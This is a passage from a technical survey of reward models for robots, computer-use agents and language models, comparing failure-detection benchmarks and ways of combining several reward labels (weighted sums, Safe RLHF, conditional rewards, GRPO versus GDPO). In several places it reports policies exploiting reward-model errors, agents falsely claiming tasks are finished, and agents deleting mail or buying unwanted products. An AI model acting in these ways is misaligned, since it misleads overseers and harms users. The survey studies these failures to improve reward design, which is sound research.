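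Some failures, such as omissions, have no location. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) scores medical notes line by line. A line that contains an invented treatment gets a low score. But when a note leaves out the patient's MRI scan, no line is wrong, so the method needs an extra score for whether that part of the note is complete.

In other tasks, the label has to cover more than one requirement. *PRO-Step* (2026) deals with models that look up documents while they reason, where a step can be logical but unsupported by the documents, or supported but illogical. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends process reward models beyond mathematics, labels a step "good" only if it is correct, easy to verify, fitting and insightful. It labels a step "bad" if checking it would take extensive effort, so a true but obscure claim about case law gets the same label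 as a false one.

Labelling the kind of error might help more in these fields than in mathematics, because different kinds need different corrections. A doctor can delete an invented treatment but has to go back to the patient's records to find a missing scan. *BioPRM* (2026) has begun to try this with laboratory protocols, giving each step a verdict and an error type. An expert can inspect the written steps of a protocol, but for agents that act in the world, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. Developers have to estimate that from the eventual outcome, so their step labels can be no better than their judgement of the outcome.

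## Unsafe, clumsy and unfinished runs by robots and computer-use agents

A reward model for robots usually takes a video as input and returns a score for how well the task is going. The video may show a collision or a book being put on the wrong shelf, but it isn't divided into written steps that an expert could check. Computer-use agents, which click and type in ordinary software, leave a similar record of up to a hundred screenshots and actions. Tests on such runs show fairly well which failures current reward models miss, but not why the models miss them.

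### Three reward models against human rankings

Tian and colleagues compared reward models' scores with human scores on runs from RoboArena. In that project, evaluators at several sites give real robots an instruction, watch different policies attempt it and score each run from 0 to 100. For each pair of runs of the same task that people scored differently, the researchers checked whether the reward model's total scores ranked the two runs in the same order. Guessing would get half of the pairs right.

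They tested three models. ReWiND learned from successful demonstrations and from altered copies that stood in for failures. GVL prompts a general-purpose model, in this case GPT-5, to score the frames of a video. Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained on progress labels generated by simple rules.

All three were fairly accurate, at 0.72 to 0.77, when a robot only had to pick something up and put it somewhere. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 0.6s for pouring and for turning objects, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for tasks that involved tools, such as erasing a whiteboard.

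All three models wrongly kept raising the reward as the robot hit the bowl with a lid. Apart from the collision, the robot's movements looked like those of a successful run.

The ranking test can't show whether a model separates clumsy runs from unfinished ones, because the human scores put both on a single scale.

### What examples of failure changed

Tian and colleagues then put examples of failure into GPT-5's prompt, without retraining it.

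| Examples in the prompt | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of common failures | Little or none |
| Descriptions with video frames of real failures | About 8% better on simple tasks, but not enough for the hardest |
| The same kind of example with a score for each moment | About 10% better even on pouring and tool use |

A language model produced the descriptions by condensing the evaluators' comments into typical failures, such as grasping the right object and then not letting go. The descriptions resemble the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues gave to a judge of medical answers. Those rubrics made the judge's rewards considerably more useful, but naming failures did little to help a model judge video. Tian and colleagues suspect that such models struggle to connect a written criterion with what a particular robot does in front of a particular camera.

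The step from the second row to the third comes closest to testing the label, because GPT-5 already had videos of failures and mainly gained scores for them. GPT-5 generated those scores itself. It scored both runs in a pair ten times, and the researchers kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the evaluator's choice between the runs, then used the worse run's scores as the example. The evaluator contributed only that choice, so part of the gain may come from showing GPT-5 that a score can fall. The scores show when a run went wrong and by how much, but not what kind of failure it was. The written descriptions and their accompanying frames came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

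### Drops and wrong placements

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* presents RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that separates some kinds of failure. It has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks with learned policies. The researchers tested 27 evaluators on it: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and one model that chooses among fixed answers.

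To make the labels, the researchers first wrote down what earns credit in each task, such as moving the right object to the right place. Annotators then marked when the robot completed something, failed an attempt or undid earlier work in each run. A program turned these marks into a score that rises and falls during the run. In one video, a robot puts books back on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over after 19.6 seconds, and the score drops to zero.

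The videos contain 17,381 one-second intervals in which this score changes, and in 1,702 of them it falls.

| What the fall followed | Number |
|---|---|
| A failed attempt | 863 |
| A drop or a failed release | 704 |
| The loss of something already achieved | 66 |
| Placing an object in the wrong place | 54 |
| An action that had no effect | 15 |

A model that often reports a fall will catch some real ones by chance. The researchers therefore compared how often each model reported a fall after a given kind of failure with how often it reported one overall. Every general-purpose model was 10 to 36 percentage points above its overall rate after drops and failed releases, but none was more than 4 points above it after wrong placements. The specialised models responded to wrong placements more often, with Robometer and VLAC-2B 19 points above their overall rates, but none caught more than half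 of them.

The survey's explanation is that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless you check the destination. The near success in the warehouse, where the box ended up one slot off, is an example of a wrong placement. Checking the rack easily catches the error, but a model that evaluates the robot's movements may miss it.

*Robometer* reports that its progress score follows different patterns for different failures. The score falls sharply after a drop or spill, levels off or wavers when a robot stalls, and stays low throughout when a robot smoothly does the wrong task. A single score would be enough to tell these failures apart if the patterns were dependable, but the paper supports them with selected examples. On RRM-Bench-1K, the model detected only 26% of all falls, and in *CriticHack* it scored runs with the wrong object higher than successes.

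The benchmark's score also leaves out harm that doesn't affect the task. Knocking over the shelf lowers the score because the books are no longer in place, but if a robot brushed against a worker's arm while carrying a book, its score would not drop.

### Good final scores and poor running scores

Final scores were much better than scores during the run. For each of 28 tasks, the researchers took the run that each model scored highest at the end. GPT-6.1 Sol's top-scored run was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Filtering by final score also worked well. Fully completed runs made up 47% of the whole set, but 93% of RoboReward's top tenth and all of Robometer's.

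None of the models reliably tracked the rises and drops in progress during a run. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two frames at a time, it detected 36% of the drops, and only a third of the drops it reported were real. When it was given the whole video, 74% of the drops it reported were real, but it detected only 24% of all drops. The typical specialised model reported a drop in a quarter of the intervals in which the robot was making progress.

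RoboReward's five grades had worked well as a training reward in simulation, but its output didn't change in 73% of the intervals, and it detected 4% of the falls. Five grades are too coarse to register most changes within a run. Its developers designed it to grade finished runs, so the researchers had to apply it to longer and longer portions of each video. The coarse grades were excellent for choosing which recordings to keep.

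A common older test doesn't reveal this weakness because it measures how closely a model's scores follow elapsed time in successful videos. A model that tracked only time would get a perfect result. RoboReward had one of the highest results among the specialised models on this test. Nearly two thirds of all the evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most runs that went backwards or ended unfinished.

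*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* concludes that the accuracy a reward model needs depends on how strongly training optimizes against it. To choose among finished runs, the model only needs to rank them correctly, but a policy trained on scores given during a run can exploit errors in those scores, as happened with step scores in mathematics. The survey cites *CriticHack*, in which training against a fixed reward model could increase both successes and wrong-object failures.

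### One output for training and another for alarms

*ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) describes a model that gives two outputs for each moment of a run. The model monitors a two-armed robot making sandwiches in six stages: bottom bun, patty, cheese, tomato, lettuce and top bun.

The smooth output is meant for training the policy. Its labels come from one fact about each failed run, the stage at which it went wrong. If a run has $N$ frames and the failing stage begins at frame $k_f$, the label for frame $k$ is

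$$v_k = \begin{cases} 0.99^{\,N-1-k} & k \le k_f \\ v_{k_f}\cdot 0.99^{\,k-k_f} & k > k_f \end{cases}$$

A typical run lasts 73 seconds at two frames per second. If the robot fails at the lettuce, the label rises from 0.23 to 0.62 over the first four stages, as in a successful run, and then declines to 0.38. The advantage is the change in this value over a short stretch, so the good early frames get credit. Labeling the whole run zero for failure would teach the model that a perfectly placed patty is a sign of failure.

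The sharp output is for safety monitoring. Its label is 0 during a mistake, even if the robot later recovers and finishes the sandwich, and 1 otherwise. An alarm needs this sudden change, which the smooth label can't provide because it never changes by more than about 1% between frames. In one demonstration, the robot skipped the lettuce after somebody disturbed it. The predicted probability of failure rose to 1.00, while the smooth value barely moved. Sa and colleagues tried using one output for both purposes, but it failed at every rate of decline they tested.

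Most labels for the sharp output can come from the robot's ordinary work. When a human operator takes over from a struggling robot, the system records the takeover, and the researchers label a short period around it as a mistake. Without labels from takeovers, the model flagged 35% of mistakes before the operator reacted. Adding them raised that share to 95%, with false alarms fixed at 5% of frames. The test also used takeovers to define mistakes, so it shows that the model can predict when operators will step in, but the test would miss a danger that operators overlook.

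A trial on the robot was less conclusive. A policy that learned from operators' corrections completed 14 of 20 sandwiches, and two versions that also used the model's outputs to weight the training data each completed 17. Sa and colleagues note that the difference could be due to chance. One version used the smooth output and the other ignored moments that the sharp output marked as mistakes, so the trial is no evidence that training needs the smooth output.

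Neither output records the kind of failure or its severity. The smooth label depends only on the stage, so a robot that hurt someone while reaching for the lettuce would get higher values than one that dropped the patty.

### Computer-use agents that say they are finished

*OSReward* tests judges of computer-use agents on 1,019 runs in web browsers, on phones and on desktop computers. Three people labelled each run independently. They agreed on 75% of the runs, and senior reviewers settled the rest.

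The grades for efficiency and alignment, which only the successes have, are 0, 0.5 or 1. Alignment here means keeping to what the user asked for. The 579 failures instead have tags for one or more causes:

- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent understands the screen but makes a bad plan, stops too early or repeats itself.
- **Action:** the plan is right, but the agent clicks the wrong spot or presses the wrong key.
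- **Perception:** the agent misreads the screen or misses something on it, such as an error message.
- **Memory:** the agent forgets or contradicts something it found out earlier.

These tags describe what went wrong inside the agent and don't record the effects on the user. If an agent completes its task but also deletes mail it was only supposed to read, its alignment grade is 0. If it deletes the mail and then fails the task, it gets no alignment grade, and its tags might match those of an agent that gave up. The benchmark can't show whether a judge separates harmless failures from harmful ones. Only one successful run had an alignment grade of 0, and the researchers removed that grade from the data as a safety concern.

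The best of 27 judges, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the right verdict on 89.7% of the runs. On a harder subset of 284 runs it was right on 69.7%, about what a judge would get by calling every run a failure. Two thirds of all the judges' errors were unfinished tasks accepted as successes. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5–7%. Judges are therefore likely to accept an agent's false claim that it has finished.

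On the harder subset, judges missed perception and action errors more often than planning errors, which tend to be visible in the agent's written thoughts. Judges had even more trouble grading how well a successful run had gone. On alignment, the best judge averaged 58.7% across the two remaining grades, while always giving the same grade would score 50%.

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) avoids the gap in the labels by having experts record success, side effects and repetition for every run. If an agent buys several products when the user wanted one, they record a side effect whether or not the task succeeded. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used 292 of these runs to test judges. On the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, all the judges scored 84–90% for needless repetition, while general language models scored only 27–34% for side effects. The side-effect scores are rough because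 only 19 of the runs had side effects, but the difference is large.

Separate labels also do little good if training doesn't use them. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a judge must assess side effects and repetition before deciding whether a run succeeded. The researchers keep a run for training only if the judge marks it as a success, regardless of those other assessments. A run in which the agent completed its task but also bought three unwanted products could therefore become a training example.

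### Missing failures, misleading cues or merged labels

The researchers mostly attribute these models' missed failures to causes other than training data that put all failures under one label. Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of failures in robot datasets. The survey and *OSReward* put more weight on misleading cues, such as elapsed time, smooth movement and an agent's claim to have finished.

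A reward model seems to need training on failures like the ones it will have to judge. Lee and colleagues found that training on real failures from one robot platform worked about as well as training on their full data for judging runs from that platform, but clearly worse on the wider benchmark, which included other robots and scenes.

*OSReward* also trained its own judges on nearly 100,000 examples, including many failures. On the harder subset, the share of failures that the smaller judge caught rose from 14% to 58%. The target verdict was simply success or failure, so a merged label was enough for a large improvement. However, much of the gain came from the judge becoming stricter, because the share of successes it accepted fell from 98% to 66%. The examples also included written reasons for each verdict, which could describe what had gone wrong.

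A lack of failed runs in the training data can't be the whole explanation. *Dream2Reward* (2026) learns only from successful demonstrations, yet its reward falls when a robot drops something or stalls, because it compares each movement with the one it predicts for a successful run. Robometer and VLAC-Cut, another specialised model, were trained on many failed runs, yet each detected only about 27% of the falls on RRM-Bench-1K. In two of the benchmark's hardest groups, VLAC-Cut also gave half of the failed runs scores typical of a success.

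The data and cue explanations overlap. In a successful demonstration, the task advances as time passes, so a model trained only on successes gets no signal to distinguish progress from elapsed time. Adding failed runs helps only if the labels fall when something goes wrong. If the labels kept rising with time, the model would still learn to treat elapsed time as progress.

Limited camera views are another possible cause. Tian and colleagues reject this as a full explanation because people can judge the same videos correctly. But hiding the decisive view made 24 of 26 evaluators on RRM-Bench-1K less accurate, and giving GPT-6.1 Sol three synchronised views improved its judgements. A model can't learn to notice contact with a worker's arm from a labelled video in which no camera shows the arm.

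### The experiment that would separate them

Testing the effect of merging requires keeping the failed runs the same and changing only their labels. Sa and colleagues did this with five ways of scoring failed runs over time. Labels that rose and then declined gave a validation loss of 0.0005, compared with 0.0018 to 0.0020 for the others. But the researchers measured each model against its own labels, so the lower loss means that these labels were easier to learn, not that they were more useful. These labels also produced the smallest gap between successful and failed runs, 0.14 compared with 0.25 or more.

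*ActProbe* (2026), which detects robot failures early, compared two kinds of label on the same runs. One marked every moment of a failed run as a failure, and the other rose gradually from 0 to 1. Neither was consistently better, which suggests that the better choice depends on the task and the model. Both kinds of label describe when a run failed but not how it failed.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of merged judgements. Its annotators compare two runs by naming qualities such as speed, safety or careful placement and picking a winner on each, rather than choosing the better run overall. One reward model takes a quality's name as input and scores a run on that quality. The policy learns which behaviour goes with which scores, so a developer can ask for high scores on every quality.

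In one simulated task, the goal is for a robot to put a nut quickly onto the right-hand peg, but the recordings show it putting the nut either quickly onto the left-hand peg or slowly onto the right-hand one. An overall preference between one of each has to favour either speed or the correct peg, while separate preferences for speed and peg can record both. Across four real tasks and two simulated ones, the method using separate preferences did 38 percentage points better than methods that used a success label or one overall preference.

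That is a large gain, but the labels weren't the only difference. The policy received several scores instead of one, and annotators gave several answers about each pair. Torne and colleagues also labelled qualities of a run rather than kinds of failure. Pala and colleagues tested merging kinds of error, which is closer to the question here, but only in mathematics.

A clean version for robots would train four reward models:

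| Model | Training data |
|---|---|
| A | Successful runs only |
| B | The same successes, plus failed runs that all have the label "bad" |
| C | The same runs as B, with a label for each kind of failure |
| D | The same as C, but with the kinds shuffled among the failed runs |

If missing data is the main problem, B should do much better than A, and C should do only slightly better than B. If merging is the problem, C should do better than both B and D. Comparing C with D matters because an extra training task can help a model even when its labels carry no information. If all four models still reward a smooth delivery to the wrong slot, the cause is more likely to be misleading cues or poor camera views, and an extra camera would help show which.

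The test should report each kind of failure separately, along with false alarms during good runs, because a model that lowers every score would otherwise look like an improvement. Researchers would then need to train a policy with each reward model and count the policy's collisions and misplaced boxes, since a reward model may detect a difference between runs without reflecting it in their scores.

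Much of the data already exists. The survey describes RoboMIND, a collection with about 5,000 failed robot runs labelled by cause, and the training data released with *OSReward* includes failure types. Researchers could train on either collection twice, once with the causes or failure types and once without them. Testing would need more failures of the rarer kinds. RRM-Bench-1K has 54 wrong placements, so a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reliably detecting an improvement from 40% to 50% would take nearly 400 wrong placements for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models judged the same runs.

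## Turning several labels back into one reward

Policy training multiplies each update by one number, the advantage, so a developer who has several labels for a run must combine them at some point. A robot that delivers dangerously and a robot that stops safely may have different labels and still get the same number.

### A weighted sum

The usual method multiplies each reward $r_k$ by a weight $w_k$ and adds the results:

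$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

The weights determine how large a gain on one label must be to offset a failure on another. Suppose a warehouse gives a robot 1 point for a delivery, adds 0.1 for every minute it saves and subtracts 0.5 if it passes too close to a worker. A shortcut past a worker that saves six minutes gains 0.6 and loses 0.5, so training favours the shortcut. Doubling the penalty raises the break-even point from five minutes to ten, but training still favours any such shortcut that saves more than ten. The rubric in which correct arithmetic offset a dangerous dose had the same weakness.

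If the penalty for danger were larger than any other reward the robot could get, nothing could make up for a dangerous action. In GRPO, though, a huge penalty lowers the group's mean reward, which is why an attempt that misplaced a box got a positive advantage when another attempt in its group ended in a collision.

Developers often choose weights by hand or by trial and error. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, calculate them from the ratings themselves. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination and protecting privacy. For each rule they computed the entropy $H_k$ of its ratings, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with high entropy turned out to be worse at picking the response that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.96 on one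 dataset and −0.84 on another. ENCORE therefore gives them less weight:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2$$

On the safety part of RewardBench, the weighted model scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a trained network. About three quarters of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tests, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, the overall score rose more, from 77.7% to 83.1%.

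These weights reflect how reliable a rule's ratings are, which has little to do with how much harm a violation does. The formula also keeps the weights close together. With yes/no ratings, entropy can't exceed 0.69, so no rule can have more than 1.41 times the weight of another. If robots hit someone once in a thousand runs and arrive late in half of them, a collision counts about 1.41 times as much as a late arrival. ENCORE is a sensible way to discount unreliable ratings, but a developer would still have to add weights for severity.

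### A limit on expected harm

A developer can also set a limit on harm and let the policy earn as much reward as it can within that limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced this approach to training language models on human feedback. They trained a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness, and a separate cost model on comparisons of harmfulness plus a label of safe or unsafe for each response. Harmful responses should get a positive cost $C$ and harmless ones a negative cost. Policy training then has to solve

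$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $d$ is a safety margin. A larger $d$ requires a lower average cost.

To solve this, they use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on cost that changes during training:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected reward and $J_C$ is the expected cost plus $d$. At any given moment, the policy learns from a weighted sum, $R - \lambda C$. The multiplier rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images, gives the update as

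$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the average cost exceeds the limit by 2, the next $\lambda$ is 1.22. *Safe RLHF-V* also divides by $1+\lambda$ to keep the size of the updates stable, so at $\lambda = 4$ reward has 20% of the weight and cost has 80%.

In 2023, Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, the figure was 2.45%, and people also rated the responses as more helpful. Each round used fresh labels, and the last two added prompts from people who had deliberately attacked the model, so the improvement can't be credited to the multiplier alone.

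A comparison with fixed weights tests the multiplier more directly. The researchers tried seven weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should favour the same policy. The multiplier's practical advantage is probably that it reaches this value without a search and can change as the policy changes.

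Annotators also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to be harmless, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the expected cost instead. The weakness of this limit is that harmless responses have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Suppose a warehouse robot's run has a cost of −1 if it hits no one and 20 if it hits someone. A robot that hits someone once in 25 runs has an average cost of −0.16, which satisfies a limit of zero.

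Later methods try to tighten the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one, HC-RLHF, that replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that must hold with high confidence. Another, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs, which makes it harder for many harmless responses to offset a few terrible ones.

### A strict order of priority

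Under a strict order, the safer run always wins, and performance on the task only breaks ties. With $s$ for safety and $t$ for the task, run A beats run B if

$$s(A) > s(B), \quad \text{or} \quad s(A) = s(B) \ \text{and} \ t(A) > t(B)$$

Here, a shortcut can never make up for danger, but the task matters only when two runs are exactly equally safe. If the warehouse measures safety as the distance in centimetres to the nearest worker, ties almost never happen, and a robot that stays at its charging station far from everyone beats any robot that delivers. A coarser pass/fail safety label works better because it produces many ties.

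Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, tried a simple version as a baseline. If both responses in a pair were safe, the more helpful one won, and otherwise the less harmful one did. They trained three models on these pairs with DPO and three more with Safe RLHF, then had GPT-4o score the results:

| Model | Strict order: helpful | Strict order: harmless | Safe RLHF: helpful | Safe RLHF: harmless |
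|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.34 | 6.37 | 5.36 | 7.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.60 | 6.53 | 5.94 | 8.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.90 | 6.31 | 3.40 | 8.47 |

Putting harmlessness first in the labels produced the less harmless model every time. This may be due more to DPO than to strict priority, because Safe RLHF used separate reward and cost models and a different training algorithm. Safe RLHF also lowered helpfulness by 1.5 points in the Mistral row, which fits Liang and colleagues' argument that it tends to make models over-cautious.

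### A reward that counts only under a condition

A condition gives priority to one reward without requiring ties. Reward $r_k$ counts only if another reward $r_l$ reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_k = r_k \cdot \mathbb{1}(r_l \ge t)$$

The last factor is 1 when $r_l$ reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the warehouse rewards speed only when nobody was in danger, a robot that takes the shortcut past a worker no longer gets the speed bonus. It still gets the reward for delivering, unless that reward is conditional too.

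It matters which reward depends on the other. If the safety reward counted only after a correct delivery, every failed run would get zero for safety, whether the robot had stopped quietly or hit someone. A policy also can't learn from a conditional reward until some runs reach the threshold.

*GDPO*, an NVIDIA study by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), compared making one reward conditional on another with weighting the rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with two yes/no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Writing less is much easier than solving the problem. When they trained a smaller model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within 100 steps while correctness fell.

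Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 barely changed how often GRPO-trained models broke the length limit on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, even though a lower weight should have shifted the balance towards correctness. The rate clearly rose only when the weight reached 0.25. When the length reward instead required a correct answer, overlong answers on AIME rose from 2.1% to 29.2% and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. Length was evidently no longer the model's main goal, though its accuracy was still below the 55.4% it had before training. Changes to the weight also had more predictable effects when the length reward required a correct answer.

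Other developers use similar conditions. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trains models to describe images and rewards good writing only if the description's length is within a set range of a reference description's length. OpenAI applies the same idea gradually by multiplying helpfulness by safety.

### What GRPO loses by adding first

Even with well-chosen rewards, GRPO can erase differences when it turns totals into advantages. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two yes/no rewards and a group of two runs, so each run's total is 0, 1 or 2.

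| Totals of the two runs | Advantages under GRPO |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

With two runs, dividing by the standard deviation preserves which run scored higher but not by how much. If one run satisfies neither requirement, the other gets the same credit whether it satisfies one or both. (The figures here use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of runs. The version in the earlier examples would give −1 and +1.)

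Leaving out the division restores that difference, giving ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1 and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2. It doesn't help when two runs reach the same total in different ways.

Leaving out the division also failed in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, rewarding both correct calls and the required format. With standard GRPO, the model produced the right format 76% of the time, averaged over five training runs, but without the division it never produced the right format.

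### Normalising each reward separately

Their remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization or GDPO, reverses the order of the steps. It normalises each reward within the group and only then adds:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is run $i$'s score on reward $k$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores on that reward. With two runs, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of ±1.41, while totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71. A last step then rescales all the advantages in the training batch so that they don't grow as the developer adds rewards.

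On the tool-calling test, GDPO raised the small model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76% to 81%. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so normalising them separately also gave format more influence. Some of the improvement could come from that change in balance rather than from any distinctions GDPO preserved.

Both rewards in the mathematics test were yes/no, which makes the comparison cleaner. These are the results on AIME:

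| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on AIME by 6.3 points for one model and 2.3 for the other. Neither model scored higher than it had before training, so GDPO reduced the accuracy lost by shortening answers. The set has only 30 problems, so 2.3 points is less than one problem. Across three models and five sets of problems, GDPO was more accurate in ten cases, GRPO in four, and they tied once. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all fifteen cases.

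GDPO also made conditional rewards work better. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% on AIME with GDPO and 53.3% with GRPO, and it gave fewer than half as many overlong answers with GDPO.

The coding test comes closest to the problem of merged failures. One version rewarded the share of tests passed, plus a bonus for brevity if every test passed. Another added a separate reward for programs that ran without crashing or failing to compile. The table gives the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile:

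| Problems | GRPO, no crash reward | GRPO with crash reward | GDPO with crash reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 25.0% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 14.1% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 7.0% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Taco | 37.7% | 30.0% | 28.0% |

Adding the reward cut crashes by 4.5 to 10.2 points under ordinary GRPO and hardly changed the share of tests passed. Switching to GDPO cut crashes by another 0.7 to 2.0 points. Most of the benefit here came from adding the label, so a separate label for a kind of failure can help a lot even if training adds the rewards together first.

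### The rarer failure costs more

GDPO keeps more distinctions than GRPO, but it may put them in the wrong order. Take a group of four warehouse runs with one reward for finishing the task and another for endangering nobody:

| Run | Task done | Nobody endangered | Add first (GRPO) | Normalise first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous delivery | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| Safe but unfinished | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.63 |
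| Safe delivery | 1 | 1 | +1.50 | +1.37 |
| Dangerous delivery | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.37 |

The figures use equal weights and leave out the batch scaling, which doesn't affect the order. GRPO gives the dangerous deliveries the same score as the safe unfinished run, while GDPO scores the dangerous deliveries higher.

The reason is how rare each failure was. Only one run in four was unfinished, so the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.50, and failing to finish lowers the score by 2.00. Two runs endangered somebody, so the safety reward has a standard deviation of 0.58, and danger lowers the score by only 1.73. If the last run had been safe but unfinished, the dangerous delivery would have scored −0.63 and the two unfinished runs −0.37, even though the delivery would have been just as dangerous.

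This could be a serious problem for a policy that is often dangerous, because the penalty for each dangerous run shrinks as more runs in the group are dangerous, up to half of them. With GRPO, any safety weight above the task weight ranks a safe unfinished run above a dangerous finished one. With GDPO, the safety weight needed also depends on the mix of runs in the group. In a group of 16 with one unfinished run and eight dangerous ones, it must be more than 2.07 times the task weight. That is the highest ratio that any mix of 16 runs requires for these two rewards, so a developer who knows about the problem can fix it by setting the safety weight to three times the task weight. With equal weights, the order of the two kinds of run under GDPO will change from group to group.

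GDPO can still erase differences between runs. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three runs score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each run has a total of 1. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. The paper says that GDPO's advantages are non-zero, which is true of each reward separately. They are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first reward and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second, but with equal weights they add up to zero for every run. If the first reward is for delivering and the second is for endangering nobody, two dangerous deliveries and one safe but unfinished run get the same combined advantage, as they do under GRPO.

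Separate normalisation preserves more of the differences between runs, but it doesn't rank them by seriousness. That ranking has to come from the weights, a condition or some other rule.

### Whether GDPO holds up elsewhere

Other 2026 results are mixed. Ye and colleagues found that GDPO improved on GRPO for image descriptions, where accuracy, coverage and writing quality conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy gain of 2% on questions about images. Both teams had built GDPO into their own systems, so they had some reason to look for settings that suited it.

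Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, used it as a rival to their own method. They trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards, including valid syntax, running without an error, passing every test and speed. The table shows the average share of problems solved across four benchmarks:

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
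| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO roughly tied with GRPO at three sizes and was 1.6 points ahead at the largest.

Hu and colleagues locate GRPO's problem in the number it divides by. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so one reward with a large range can dominate it. In their example, a single reward out of three supplies 91% of the sum. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations $\rho_{lm}$, which don't depend on range:

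$$A_i = \frac{\sum_l \big(r_{l,i} - \text{mean}(r_l)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_l\sum_m \rho_{lm}}}$$

The numerator is still the ordinary total minus its mean, so the developer's weights keep their meaning. But runs with equal totals still get equal advantages. In the two-run example, CorrGRPO gives ±0.5 for all three pairs of totals, the kind of collapse GDPO was designed to prevent. CorrGRPO still had the best average at every size. This suggests the collapse did little damage on these coding tasks, perhaps because most of the seven rewards rise and fall together, since a program has to compile before it can run and run before it can pass a test.

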